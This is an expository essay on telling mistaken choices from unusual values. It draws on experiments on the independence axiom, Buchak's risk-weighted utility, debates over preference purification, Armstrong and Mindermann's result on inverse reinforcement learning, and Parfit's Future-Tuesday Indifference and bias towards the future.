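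The online participants also took a test of whether they stop to question a tempting wrong answer. When their choices conflicted with independence, those who scored below average changed their choices 36 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 17 per cent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. If people changed their choices mainly because they were persuaded by independence, we would expect the more reflective participants to do so more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these correlations are hard to interpret.

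One participant switched every choice that broke the rule to what the rule recommended, and wrote that the original choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". This person may have had no settled preference and used the rule to form one, which would be sensible.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for repeated observations from the same people. When revising their choices, people favoured the standard rule over its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The researchers then tested irrelevant alternatives online with 451 Americans, who corrected on average 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its reverse. This confirms the earlier result, though the effect was much smaller. Worryingly, 51 per cent had selected the reverse rule at the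 start, compared with 78 per cent for the standard one.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it, but also that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated rules. Someone who understands independence and rejects it has a preference that the theory leaves out, whereas someone who doesn't understand it might well revise her choices after a better explanation. People might leave a conflict in place for either reason, or because they are tired. They left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, though this difference could be due to chance.

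### Giving people a reason to break the rule

People who approve of a rule illustrated with coloured circles may not realise what they would have to give up to follow it. Herweg and colleagues also worried that the reversed rules had made the standard ones look good by comparison. They left out the reversed rules and used gambles that might give people a reason to violate a standard rule. In one pair, the first gamble pays €30 with a 20 per cent chance, €9 with a 42 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. The second is slightly worse, because its chance of €9 is only 38 per cent. But the numbers that win €30 in the second gamble win nothing in the first, so someone who picks the first could find out that she would have won €30 with the second. She might choose the second to avoid that regret.

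Participants could later revise any of their choices, including those that had broken no rule. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it. Of the violations they could classify, nearly 70 per cent were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants, and 52 per cent of these intentionally broke at least one rule. One of the four rules they tested forbids the Allais choices by requiring that a preference between two gambles not reverse when a different outcome replaces one they share. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for this rule too.

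These figures depend heavily on which gambles the researchers used, so they do not show how often people's violations are mistakes in general. Nielsen and Rehbeck also chose gambles that were likely to produce violations, but not the kind of violations people might have reasons to defend.

People are more willing to revise when the conflict comes from how a question is worded. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments. They presented some choices in several ways that expected utility theory treats as equivalent, pointed out inconsistent answers, and let the students reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted almost all of the axioms better. The students were not shown the axioms, so they could not simply follow a rule, although someone told that two of her answers conflict may assume they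 ought to match. Still, a student who gives different answers to two descriptions of the same investment probably does not care about the description for its own sake, whereas someone who chooses A and D may care about certainty.

We can't easily tell whether the revisions lasted in most of these studies. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory sessions took about an hour, so people revised their choices soon after making them, and the researchers did not ask again later. A lasting revision would be better evidence that someone had corrected a mistake, but it would not be conclusive, because in the choice-blindness experiments people's political opinions were still shifted a week later toward answers they had never given.

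### A reasonable attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends people who choose A and D. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble to someone is the average of what its outcomes are worth to her, weighted by how likely they are. Buchak thinks she also has to decide how much weight to give the worse outcomes relative to the better ones. The average is a good guide for someone who will face the same gamble hundreds of times, but people usually face a choice like Allais's once. On her view, two people with the same aims and beliefs could reasonably differ in how much they would risk for a chance of doing better.

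Buchak's alternative is *risk-weighted expected utility*, which starts with the worth of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the weights are lower than the probabilities. Suppose her weights are the squares of the probabilities, and that getting nothing is worth 0 to her, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2.

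| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

She prefers A to B and D to C. Reducing the chance of a million from certainty to 99 per cent lowers the gamble's value to her by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, while reducing it from 11 to 10 per cent lowers the value by only 0.0021.

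If Buchak is right, this woman has not overlooked anything, and no table should persuade her otherwise. Giving up D for C, as Savage did, would not even be the right correction for her. At the values she places on money, expected utility theory recommends B and D, so if she decided that she had been too cautious, she should give up A for B. She should switch to C only if the $5 million is worth less than 1.1 to her, which would mean she had misjudged how much she cares about money.

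Buchak treats a person's attitude to risk as part of how they pursue what they care about, not as another thing they care about for its own sake. But their preferences depend on it as much as on their values, and they can discover, form or lose it in the same ways as a value.

Defenders of independence can reply that someone with this attitude is open to exploitation. Suppose she holds B and pays a small fee to exchange it for A. She then learns whether the winning ticket is between 12 and 100. If it is, B would have paid the same million, and she has wasted the fee. If it isn't, A still gives her a certain million, worth 1, but B now offers a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which by her weights is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She therefore pays again to get B back. In both cases she would have been better off keeping B.

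She can avoid this by thinking ahead, like the professor whose dean kept offering him contracts. If she realises that she would exchange A for B again, she can keep B and pay nothing. But then she cannot get A, the option she likes best, unless she can commit herself to keeping it. This is a real loss, and she may decide that it is a good reason to give up her caution. She would then be changing her attitude because it kept her from getting A, not discovering that she had never been cautious.

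Savage's reversal was a discovery only if he had no such attitude, or if his original choices did not express it. Suppose Ana chooses A and D, and her friend wants to know whether she has made a mistake. He could show her Savage's table, and then the same gambles arranged in a way that suits Buchak's view:

| | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
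| B | 99% | 10% |
| C | 11% | 0% |
| D | 10% | 10% |

He should let her keep both choices if she wants to, and ask her about similar gambles months later without showing her either table. If she switches to C whichever table she sees last, and still makes the equivalent choice months later, choosing D was probably a slip. If her answer depends on which table she saw last, she probably had no settled preference. If she goes back to A and D whenever there is no table in front of her, and has regularly paid far more to remove the last percentage point of a risk than to take one point off a large risk, then seeing her friend's table made her temporarily give up an attitude she really has rather than correct a mistake.

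## Whether a mistake can be told from an unusual value

Ana's friend could ask her about the gambles again months later. But someone who has only a record of a person's choices must first decide which were mistakes, and can easily take an unusual value for a mistake.

Suppose Ana's cafeteria offers cake and fruit at lunch, one in front of the other. Over 100 lunches, she takes cake 40 times out of 50 when it is in front and 10 times out of 50 when it is behind the fruit. At least three accounts fit this record equally well. Ana may prefer fruit but take whichever dessert catches her eye first, and the one in front does so four days out of five. She may prefer cake but choose in the same way. Or she may like taking what is in front because it saves her deciding, and enjoy reaching past it one day in five for a change.

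| Account | Which choices were mistakes | Best arrangement for her |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers fruit, easily distracted | All 50 times she took cake | Fruit in front |
| Prefers cake, easily distracted | All 50 times she took fruit | Cake in front |
| Likes taking what is in front | None | Either |

Recording more lunches of the same kind would not help. Suppose a nutritionist starts out 70 per cent confident in the first account, 25 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the third. If *L* is the probability of Ana's record on each account, then by Bayes' rule his confidence in the first account after seeing the record should be

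0.70*L* / (0.70*L* + 0.25*L* + 0.05*L*) = 0.70

He has learned nothing about which account is true, and he would still be 70 per cent confident after 10,000 lunches. If he accepts the most likely account for everyone with a record like Ana's, he will conclude that they all prefer fruit. Even if his starting percentages were accurate, he would be wrong about 30 people in every 100, the ones with the less common values. He would call it a lapse when they chose cake, although he had no evidence that it was one.

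He can infer more from the record by assuming more. Suppose he assumes that on a share *d* of days Ana takes the dessert in front because it distracts her, and that on the other days she takes what she really wants, which is cake on a share *c* of those days. She then takes cake with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*c* = 0.8 when it is in front and (1 − *d*)*c* = 0.2 when it is behind. So *d* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.5, which means that she has no steady preference for either dessert. This excludes the first two accounts, but only because he assumed that taking a dessert because it is in front is a mistake, and that Ana makes no other kind.

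### Correcting people's preferences for them

Economists face this problem whenever people's choices depend on something that does not seem to matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Owning the mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

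Many behavioural economists respond with *preference purification*. They treat such inconsistencies as mistakes, try to work out what the person would have chosen without them, and measure how well off she is by these corrected preferences. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the case for "nudging" people towards better decisions, describe a bad decision as one people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

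One method, from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, discards choices that people made while something impaired their attention or judgement, and ranks two options only if the remaining choices are consistent. If an economist discards Ana's lunches with cake in front, because the cake caught her attention, he is left with 50 lunches, and she took fruit at 40 of them. If he discards the lunches with fruit in front instead, he is left with 50 lunches, and she took cake at 40 of them. If he keeps them all, her choices depend on the arrangement, so he cannot rank the two desserts. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some options will stay unranked, which protects people with unusual values better than a guess would. But the economist has to decide what counts as an impairment.

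Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor estimates how much weight the patient gave to different probabilities, then replaces these weights with the probabilities themselves, as expected utility theory requires. Infante and colleagues ask what error this corrects. People who face Allais's gambles know the probabilities, because the experimenter has told them. Choosing as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities is not evidence that they have any. If Buchak is right that a cautious person may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes, the doctor could override a patient's real attitude to risk while trying to respect her wishes.

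### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification depends on a strange picture of the mind, which treats each person as if she had an *inner rational agent* trapped inside a psychological shell of hunger, habit and inattention. The inner agent's preferences are consistent and do not depend on context. Economists who purify preferences try to remove the shell's effects and identify what the inner agent wants. They use psychology to explain the shell, but not to explain how the inner agent comes to have its preferences.

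Infante and colleagues question whether the inner agent can be identified with slow, reflective thinking, which some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. They say reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. If so, there is little reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a full set of consistent preferences on its own.

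They test the picture with an imaginary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he will still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. His choices could then depend on the display just as Joe's do.

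Joe never had a ranking of the two desserts. SuperReasoner could make one up to satisfy someone who insists that a rational person must have one, but we would learn nothing about Joe from it. An economist who attributed the made-up ranking to Joe would be forming a preference for him while claiming to reveal one he already had.

The argument shows that Ana could reason flawlessly and still have no steady preference beneath her varying choices, so the way her choices vary with the display doesn't prove that any of them was a mistake. People may still have steady preferences, though. Ana might really prefer fruit and be absent-minded at lunch.

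Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could claim less. An economist mapping unemployment may need to give everyone one home address, though some people have two homes and some have none. He can assign the addresses somewhat arbitrarily without claiming to have discovered where these people really live. A doctor could similarly tidy up a patient's answers to use them in a calculation, and call the result a simplification. This is more honest, but someone who wants to know what the patient values would still have to go back to the original answers.

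### Regret, and the closest consistent person

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a version of preference purification. *On the Econ within* (Hausman 2016) questions the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. It describes a Joe who is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from such ordinary facts, without supposing that Joe has another agent inside him, that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do and that he would prefer fruit if his thinking were not flawed.

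Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in a paper also called *‘On the Econ within’*. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks there is a place for spontaneity. When he looks in the mirror at his expanding waistline, he regrets eating cake. But if he were hungry in the cafeteria and found he had brought only enough money for fruit, he would regret that. Asking which is the true Joe doesn't help, because he might answer differently in front of the mirror and in the cafeteria.

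This is a good answer to anyone who relies on a single episode of regret. It is less convincing if Joe regrets the cake an hour later, the next morning and the next time he joins the queue, but regrets the fruit only when he is hungry and standing in front of a cake. A preference for fruit would then explain his regrets better, and Hausman could say so without assuming an inner agent. But he would need to check Joe's regrets in many situations, including ones where Joe might regret having been so careful.

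In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2022) defends purification differently. He thinks Infante and colleagues mean procedural rationality, while he relies on structural rationality, or coherence among a person's attitudes. He defines a person's purified preferences as those of a structurally rational version of her whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her own. No part of her needs to have already worked out these preferences, so Beck doesn't have to assume an inner rational agent.

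Suppose Ana intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to her, but intends to have cake. Her attitudes don't fit together. They would fit if she intended to have fruit but, as Beck acknowledges, they would also fit if she stopped intending to stay healthy. Each repair changes one attitude, so both versions of Ana seem equally close to the real one. Counting changes is also not always a good measure of closeness, because some attitudes matter more to a person than others.

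Beck breaks the tie with a claim most people would accept, that living healthily is generally good for people. He treats preferences as evidence of how well someone's life is going, so other evidence can count too. He would not use this claim to overrule someone whose attitudes already fit together. If Lena wants cake every day and has no intention of staying healthy, her consistent preference is better evidence of what is good for her than a general truth about people.

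Beck's tie-breaker may be a sensible way to judge welfare, but it is not a neutral way to find out what people value. Suppose Ana loves cake as much as Lena does, but also has a half-hearted intention to stay healthy that she picked up from a poster. The tie-breaker favours the version of Ana who eats fruit, even though the intention may be the attitude she cares about least. Someone who used it to identify values would credit everyone in Ana's position with the more common value. They would not make this change to people like Lena, but only because those people are already consistent.

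Beck also needs to know whether Ana's attitudes conflict at all. As with Maurice's evenings at home, that depends on which outcomes count as the same, so someone must first decide whether Ana is allowed to care about a dessert's position.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The three accounts of Ana's lunches illustrate a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of computational methods meant to infer what people want from what they do. The paper divides a person into two parts. A *reward function* scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1 by how much she values it. A *planner* turns any reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what she does in each situation. The planner therefore includes all her biases and mistakes as well as her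 skill at getting what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's environment and her entire policy, so he can already predict everything she would do. They prove that he still cannot work out her reward function and planner from this, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy, we can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

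A simpler Ana, who always takes the dessert in front, shows what this allows:

| Account | Score for dessert in front | Score for dessert behind | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the one in front, whatever the scores |

The rational Ana, who always gets what she most wants, behaves identically in every cafeteria to an anti-rational Ana who has the opposite values and always gets what she least wants. The same reversal works for any planner *p* and reward function *R*. If −*p* is the planner that treats any reward function as *p* treats its negative, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so a person with the opposite values and the opposite way of pursuing them behaves identically.

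When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits Ana's behaviour can generate that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. All three accounts in the table need only the behaviour and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing an account also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible account of someone's values is about as simple as its opposite. This assumes a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. One could contrive a language that made any chosen account the shortest.

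Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would find sensible is more complex than these strange ones. A sensible account has to specify exactly how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are biased, and philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

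Critics have replied that this does not show that a sensible account is more complex than it needs to be. Human behaviour is complicated, and describing people's actual values and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. The same argument would count against the search for simple laws in physics, since a physicist could always replace the laws of nature with a single law that everything happens as it does. Few people conclude from this that the search is hopeless.

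This is a serious objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't help with the reversed accounts, because a program that picks the lowest number is just as short as one that picks the highest. A better answer to those accounts is that nobody could have the opposite of all the values she pursues, because valuing something partly means tending to pursue it. That seems right, and it rules out the anti-rational Ana. But it is a claim about what values are, and the observer doesn't learn it from the record. It also allows for occasional lapses, so he cannot use it to identify which of Ana's 100 lunches were lapses.

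An observer can learn much more about a person's values if he can assume that she chooses well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assumes that he knows how her actions lead from one situation to the next and how much she discounts the future, and that she chooses optimally apart from a specified kind of randomness. Her behaviour then determines her reward function except for a term that depends only on the situations she passes through. Using the series of job offers to tell whether Ana had changed a belief or a value required a similar assumption, that she takes the job with the higher expected utility. Without that assumption, the observer couldn't rule out that she refused the third job because she is bad at weighing salaries.

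Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, warns against taking the theorem as a reason to doubt everything. People judge one another's wants fairly well and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. He and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One way to give a program such assumptions is to label some examples, such as a choice that everyone agrees was a mistake, and let it generalise from them. Armstrong hopes that a few examples would let the program make sense of everything else people have written about wants and mistakes. But he also says that some biases may resemble tastes more than they resemble other biases, and then a few examples would not teach the program to tell biases from tastes. He thinks this is true of *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number a person has just seen affects how much she will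 pay for something. Formally, it looks much like a taste for paying more after seeing large numbers.

### What further evidence assumes

An observer can use evidence besides the record of Ana's lunches, and the kind that requires the fewest assumptions is evidence of a mistake about plain fact. If the cake hid the fruit completely and Ana thought the fruit had run out, she didn't choose cake over fruit on those days. Similarly, Infante and colleagues think it reasonable to call it a mistake when households, finding tariffs hard to compare, buy identical energy from a supplier that charges them more. This still assumes that the customer cares about the bill and not about who sends it. Someone who pays extra to support a local firm has made no mistake, and asking her would usually show whether that was her reason.

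Evidence about how a person reached a choice can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons, so an observer who could follow her reasoning would know what she wanted. If Alice were a real person, the observer would also need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards, the money and Bob. Even clear evidence of how someone chose may not show whether she made a mistake. If a camera showed that Ana never looked at the dessert behind, she might have been distracted, or she might like not having to decide.

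Ana's own verdict is more informative, though a sceptic could treat her words as more behaviour to explain. Her friend can rely on them only by assuming that she mostly says what she thinks and knows something about what she wants. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If different biases affect the two, the gaps between them may help to separate biases from values. For example, people discount the future less in what they say they want than in how they act. But someone who trusts approval over choices is assuming that it better reflects a person's values. Ana may approve of fruit because her colleagues do, and her approval, rather than her choice, would then need correcting.

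The same goes for regret. If Ana regrets 45 of the 50 times she took cake and only 3 of the 50 times she took fruit, the first account of her lunches looks much better than the other two. But to call the cakes mistakes, her friend has to give her later judgement more authority than the one she made when she was hungry. That is a judgement about how to live, and someone who values spontaneity might reject it. Her friend also has to distinguish regret from guilt. Someone raised to think dessert is shameful may feel bad after every slice and still be glad, on the whole, that she eats cake.

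Her friend could instead show Ana the record and then let her decide how the cafeteria arranges the next day's desserts. If she prefers fruit and knows she is easily distracted, she will probably ask for the fruit in front. If she prefers cake, she will probably ask for the cake in front. If she just likes taking whatever is in front, she may say she doesn't mind, and be puzzled that anyone thought she had a problem. This lets her say which of her choices were mistakes, and none of the three answers counts against her.

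Ana's friend should ask her at different times of day. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack for delivery a week later, and the workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. If Ana asks for fruit in front after she has eaten and cake in front when she is hungry, her answer again depends on context. If she then looks at both answers and still can't say which she would rather stand by, her friend has no reason to call either a mistake.

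## Whether a consistent agent can be irrational in what it cares about

Suppose Ana knows all the relevant facts, her preferences are consistent, and she gives the same answers whether she is hungry or full. Hume would say that we have no further grounds to call her irrational. To test his claim, philosophers have imagined people who make no mistakes but care about very odd things.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

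Derek Parfit described the best known of these people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man is a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. On a Monday, he would choose an agonising operation the next day over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. Parfit called this attitude *Future-Tuesday Indifference*.

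The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. His preferences don't form a cycle either. On Monday, he ranks a painless week equal to a week with agony on Tuesday, and ranks both above a week with slight pain on Wednesday.

Parfit still called the man irrational. In Parfit's view, Hume was wrong to suppose that reasoning concerns only beliefs. People also have reasons for acting, and Parfit held that a desire is open to rational criticism if it provides no such reason. The reason is usually a feature of the thing wanted, as when someone reads a book because it is witty. The man prefers the worse of two pains because it will come on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

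Parfit used this charge sparingly. He thought nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or hating the sound of squeaking chalk. He called Thomas Nagel's example of a desire that there be parsley on the moon an excellent whim. He allowed that someone may rationally choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen himself. In his view, the clearest irrationality is to care less about a pain only because of when or where it occurs, when this draws an arbitrary line. Another of his imagined men cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. A third man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help people a mile and a quarter away.

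These men may be inconsistent after all. The philosopher Richard Chappell says in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) that Future-Tuesday Indifference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike, and that a more coherent set of desires would treat Tuesdays like other days. But a pain on a Tuesday and a pain on another day are alike only if the day doesn't matter, and to this man it does. The same difficulty arose with Maurice's evenings at home.

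An attitude can also be just as strange without making any exceptions. A woman might care about a future pain in proportion to the hours of daylight on that day. Where she lives, midsummer has 16 hours of daylight and midwinter has 8, so she would rather have 90 minutes of agony in December than an hour in June. She applies the same rule to every day of the year, with no cutoff. If she is irrational, it is because daylight is no reason to care more about pain, and requiring her to be consistent does not establish that.

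### What the man would be like

Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper about "ideally coherent eccentrics". Chappell discusses her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two ways of imagining the man. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he plots to make himself suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Our complaint may then be a moral one, that the man imposes suffering on someone who objects to it.

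In the second, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain before, during and after it. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that a bizarre evolutionary history made him this way. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be from the pain of hot coals. He wouldn't suffer from a Tuesday operation as we would, so it seems sensible for him to choose it. Street argues that once we imagine him in detail, he is very unlike us but not obviously irrational.

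Chappell objects that she has overlooked a third reading. Indy's detachment does not depend on what day he thinks it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no other way to tell what day it was, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So his preferences may depend on how much he will suffer rather than on the date. Chappell instead imagines a man whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about Tuesdays as such.

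Chappell devised a choice that distinguishes the two. Indy must choose whether a machine will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday or moderately on Wednesday. If he picks Tuesday, the machine will make sure he suffers, if necessary by first convincing him that it is Wednesday, so he can't defend his choice by saying that he won't really suffer. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

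Chappell is right that Indy is not the man Parfit described, because Parfit's man minds pain normally on Tuesdays. But Chappell's own man may not fit Parfit's description either, since the pain might not hurt him fully unless the machine deceived him about the date. Street's first reading fits best. In that reading, the man knows on Monday that by Tuesday afternoon he will be desperate for the operation to stop. His change of mind at midnight complicates the case, but ordinary people change their minds about pain too. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, then easing it off hair by hair when the moment comes.

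Chappell says that choosing the greater suffering on Tuesday seems intuitively irrational, but he gives no further argument that it is. Street could answer that it seems irrational because we find it hard to imagine being someone who would make that choice.

### Caligula and the grass counter

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass.

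Neither man has to draw an arbitrary line. Caligula could care about suffering in proportion to its amount, wherever and whenever it occurs, and so treat like cases alike more strictly than most people who love their families. If the Tuesday man's fault is arbitrariness, Caligula does not share it, yet many people would be at least as sure that something is wrong with Caligula. Part of their reaction is surely horror at what he would do. They can call him cruel and lock him up without thinking he has made an error, just as Williams was willing to call people cruel but not irrational.

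Parfit also held that it is irrational to want something worth avoiding. To criticize Caligula on this ground, he would have to show that other people's suffering is worth avoiding even for someone who delights in it. But he conceded that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. Caligula goes further and wants people to suffer, but if indifference isn't a failure of reason, it is hard to see how this desire could be one.

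The grass counter is more puzzling than horrifying. Rawls thought that anyone who met him would first try other explanations, such as that he was neurotic and had turned to grass out of an aversion to other people. But if it was the man's nature to enjoy only this, and nobody could change that, Rawls accepted that counting grass was good for him. This order seems right, because a friend need not first decide whether grass is worth counting to find out whether the man was avoiding people because of a false belief about them.

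Our reactions to these people are weaker evidence of irrationality because they depend so much on how familiar an attitude is. Suppose a river floods both sides of a national border, and a woman gives money to victims a mile inside her own country but nothing to those a mile outside it. Few people would call her irrational, though many would think Parfit's man with his one-mile limit was crazy. She could mention shared laws and taxes to justify this, but people who give this way may never have thought about those, and we don't usually ask. We seem to demand a justification from him and not from her partly because we know many people like her.

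In a 1995 interview, Parfit said that Future-Tuesday Indifference is like the ordinary tendency to care more about the near future, only more obviously arbitrary. He was replying to people who think it too crazy to discuss, and he wanted the strange case to cast doubt on the common one. A Humean can reverse the argument and say that people who excuse the common attitude have no good ground for condemning the strange one.

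### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

An attitude that most people share makes a better test, because we can't be reacting to its strangeness. Parfit described one in *Rationality and Time*. A patient is in hospital for an operation that is completely safe but very painful. Patients can't have an anaesthetic because they have to cooperate with the surgeon, but afterwards staff give them a drug that makes them forget the operation. He wakes up and asks the nurse whether he has had his yet. She knows he is one of two patients but can't remember which. One suffered for ten hours yesterday, and the other will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit would hope to be the one who suffered yesterday, and thought most people would agree.

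The preference does not depend on the drug. In a second version, the patient remembers being in pain but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain yesterday and it is over, or he had two hours yesterday and has one more hour to come. He hopes he had the five hours, even though that would mean more pain in his life overall.

Philosophers call this attitude *bias towards the future*. According to *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, recent experiments support the common belief that people have this bias about pleasure and pain, but whether they show it depends on whether the event is good or bad and whether it happens to them or someone else. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that equal concern for every part of one's conscious life was central to the common idea of pursuing pleasure rationally. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward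 the Future*, replies that Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong about the common idea, because most of us have firm preferences that conflict with such equal concern.

Parfit argued that our inability to change the past doesn't justify the bias, because people still worry about a future they can't change. A prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him this afternoon, whatever he does, does not feel as if the torture were already over. Parfit also thought that the bias is bad for us. He imagined a man called Timeless, who is as distressed by past pains as by future ones and as pleased by past pleasures as by future ones. Timeless would get no relief from knowing that a pain was over, but as he grew old he would have more and more to look back on with pleasure.

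Bias towards the future has the two features that Parfit thought made the Tuesday man so clearly irrational. It depends on when a pain occurs, which doesn't affect how much it hurts. It also draws a sharp line at the present, so that an hour of agony matters enormously if it is about to start and hardly at all if it has just ended. Yet most people would not call the patient irrational. Anyone who agrees with them but condemns the Tuesday man has to explain why it matters that a pain is over but not that it falls on a Tuesday. There may well be a good explanation, but it would have to be about what is worth caring about, because both men can have consistent preferences. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that common sense about which attitudes to time are rational is surprisingly hard to justify.

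### Dougherty's case against the bias

In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) accepts that the patient's preference is irrational too. He describes Victoria, who considers one hour of future pain as bad as five hours of past pain, and discounts past pleasure at the same rate. She visits a restaurant that asks customers to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Beforehand, she expects 50 minutes of pleasure, which she values at $1 a minute, so she takes out $50. After the meal, those 50 minutes are worth only as much to her as 10 future minutes, so she leaves $10.

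On another occasion, she has a free hour and can either mow the lawn or sunbathe. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her at any time. Before the hour, the pain of mowing counts for −10 and the pleasure of sunbathing for 10, but afterwards they count for only −2 and 2.

| | Value before the hour | Value after the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mowing | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Sunbathing | 10 | 2 |

Victoria sunbathes and then wishes she had mown the lawn, although the sun was just as pleasant as she expected. Dougherty thinks she is irrational in both cases, and uses them to support the first premise of a general argument:

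1. If someone is indifferent between an amount of some good, such as money, and an experience that is still to come, she must also be indifferent between the same amount and that experience once it is past.
2. If she is indifferent between one thing and a second, and between the second and a third, she must be indifferent between the first and the third.
3. She must therefore be indifferent between having the experience in the future and having had it in the past.

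Only the second premise is a consistency requirement, and Victoria can satisfy it without giving up her bias. She values a future minute of pleasure at $1 and a past minute at 20 cents, and she prefers the future minute. These attitudes are consistent at any one time. The first premise rules them out by requiring that how much she values the meal not depend on whether it is over.

Dougherty accepts that people can blamelessly change their preferences in many ways. But he argues that money spent now will not be there later, so a person needs a settled view of how to trade pleasures for other goods, one that her past, present and future selves can share. He adds that people do make these trades without regard to whether the pleasure is past or future, though he also cites experiments by Eugene Caruso and colleagues in which people's decisions did depend on this.

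Someone who would pay $50 after the meal might still have the bias. She could stick to the price she set beforehand because she wants to be able to rely on her own plans. So her payment wouldn't show that past and future pleasures matter equally to her.

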